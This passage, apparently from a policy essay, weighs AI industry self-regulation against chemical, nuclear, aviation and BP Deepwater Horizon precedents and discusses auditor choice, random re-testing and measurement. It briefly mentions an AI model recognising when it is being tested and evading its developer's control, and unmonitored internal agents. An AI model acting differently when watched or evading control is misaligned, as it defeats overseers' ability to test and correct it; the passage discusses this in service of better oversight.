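Sanctions exist in law but are mostly untested. Neither the EU nor California had fined a frontier developer under its AI law by early December. The industry's own bodies have no published penalties, much like the early Responsible Care programme.

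Shared fate is weaker in AI than it looks. A catastrophe could bring strict rules for every developer, but smaller failures can help rivals. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, its competitors could keep selling theirs. Shared fate also may not be enough by itself. The Bhopal disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, yet the industry's Responsible Care program showed no measurable benefit. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when the whole industry bears the cost of a failure, each company is tempted to let the others do the work. Nuclear operators were tempted too, but their peers inspected them and their insurers took notice.

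The lack of a capable regulator is harder to fix. The FAA had decades of experience and far more engineers than any AI safety institute, and it still lost track of one piece of software. A government that delegated AI testing today would hand over work it had never learned to do.

A government could fairly quickly change who chooses the auditor. Under the White House Accord, each of the six companies hires its own, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Gujarat's reform would need some adjustment for AI, because an evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings. An assigned evaluator would also need a legal right to enter.

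Random checks would need to change too. If a second laboratory repeats a random 20% of an evaluator's tests, an evaluator who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one of those tests repeated, but one who falsifies only the result that decides whether a model is released has a 20% chance of having that test repeated. With half a dozen leading developers, an agency could repeat every decisive test.

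### Why AI has no equivalent of an emissions reading

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. The colleges in Gujarat tested waste water that was itself harmful, so a lower reading meant less harm. The closest equivalent in AI is the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops, which a second evaluator could measure again. But that share is only loosely related to the chance that someone builds a weapon, and it does not measure whether a model would evade its developer's control.

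Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the visit, so the colleges arrived unannounced. Testing an AI model without warning doesn't help if the model can recognise a test.

An easily measured figure can also improve while a more serious danger is neglected. In 2009 the oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years. The following year a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) found that BP had concentrated on preventing ordinary workplace injuries and neglected the processes that prevent explosions. The commission concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would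 not be sufficient. An AI developer could similarly halve its rate of successful jailbreaks while the risk from its unmonitored internal agents grew.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law had forced every large plant, member or not, to publish comparable figures. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody could do such a study of the Frontier Model Forum's members today, because no register lists comparable results for members and non-members.

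A legislature could start one by requiring every large developer to publish its results on the same secret tests, how many hours testers needed to get around its safeguards, and its serious incidents. But a simple count of incidents could make a more careful developer look worse, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks.
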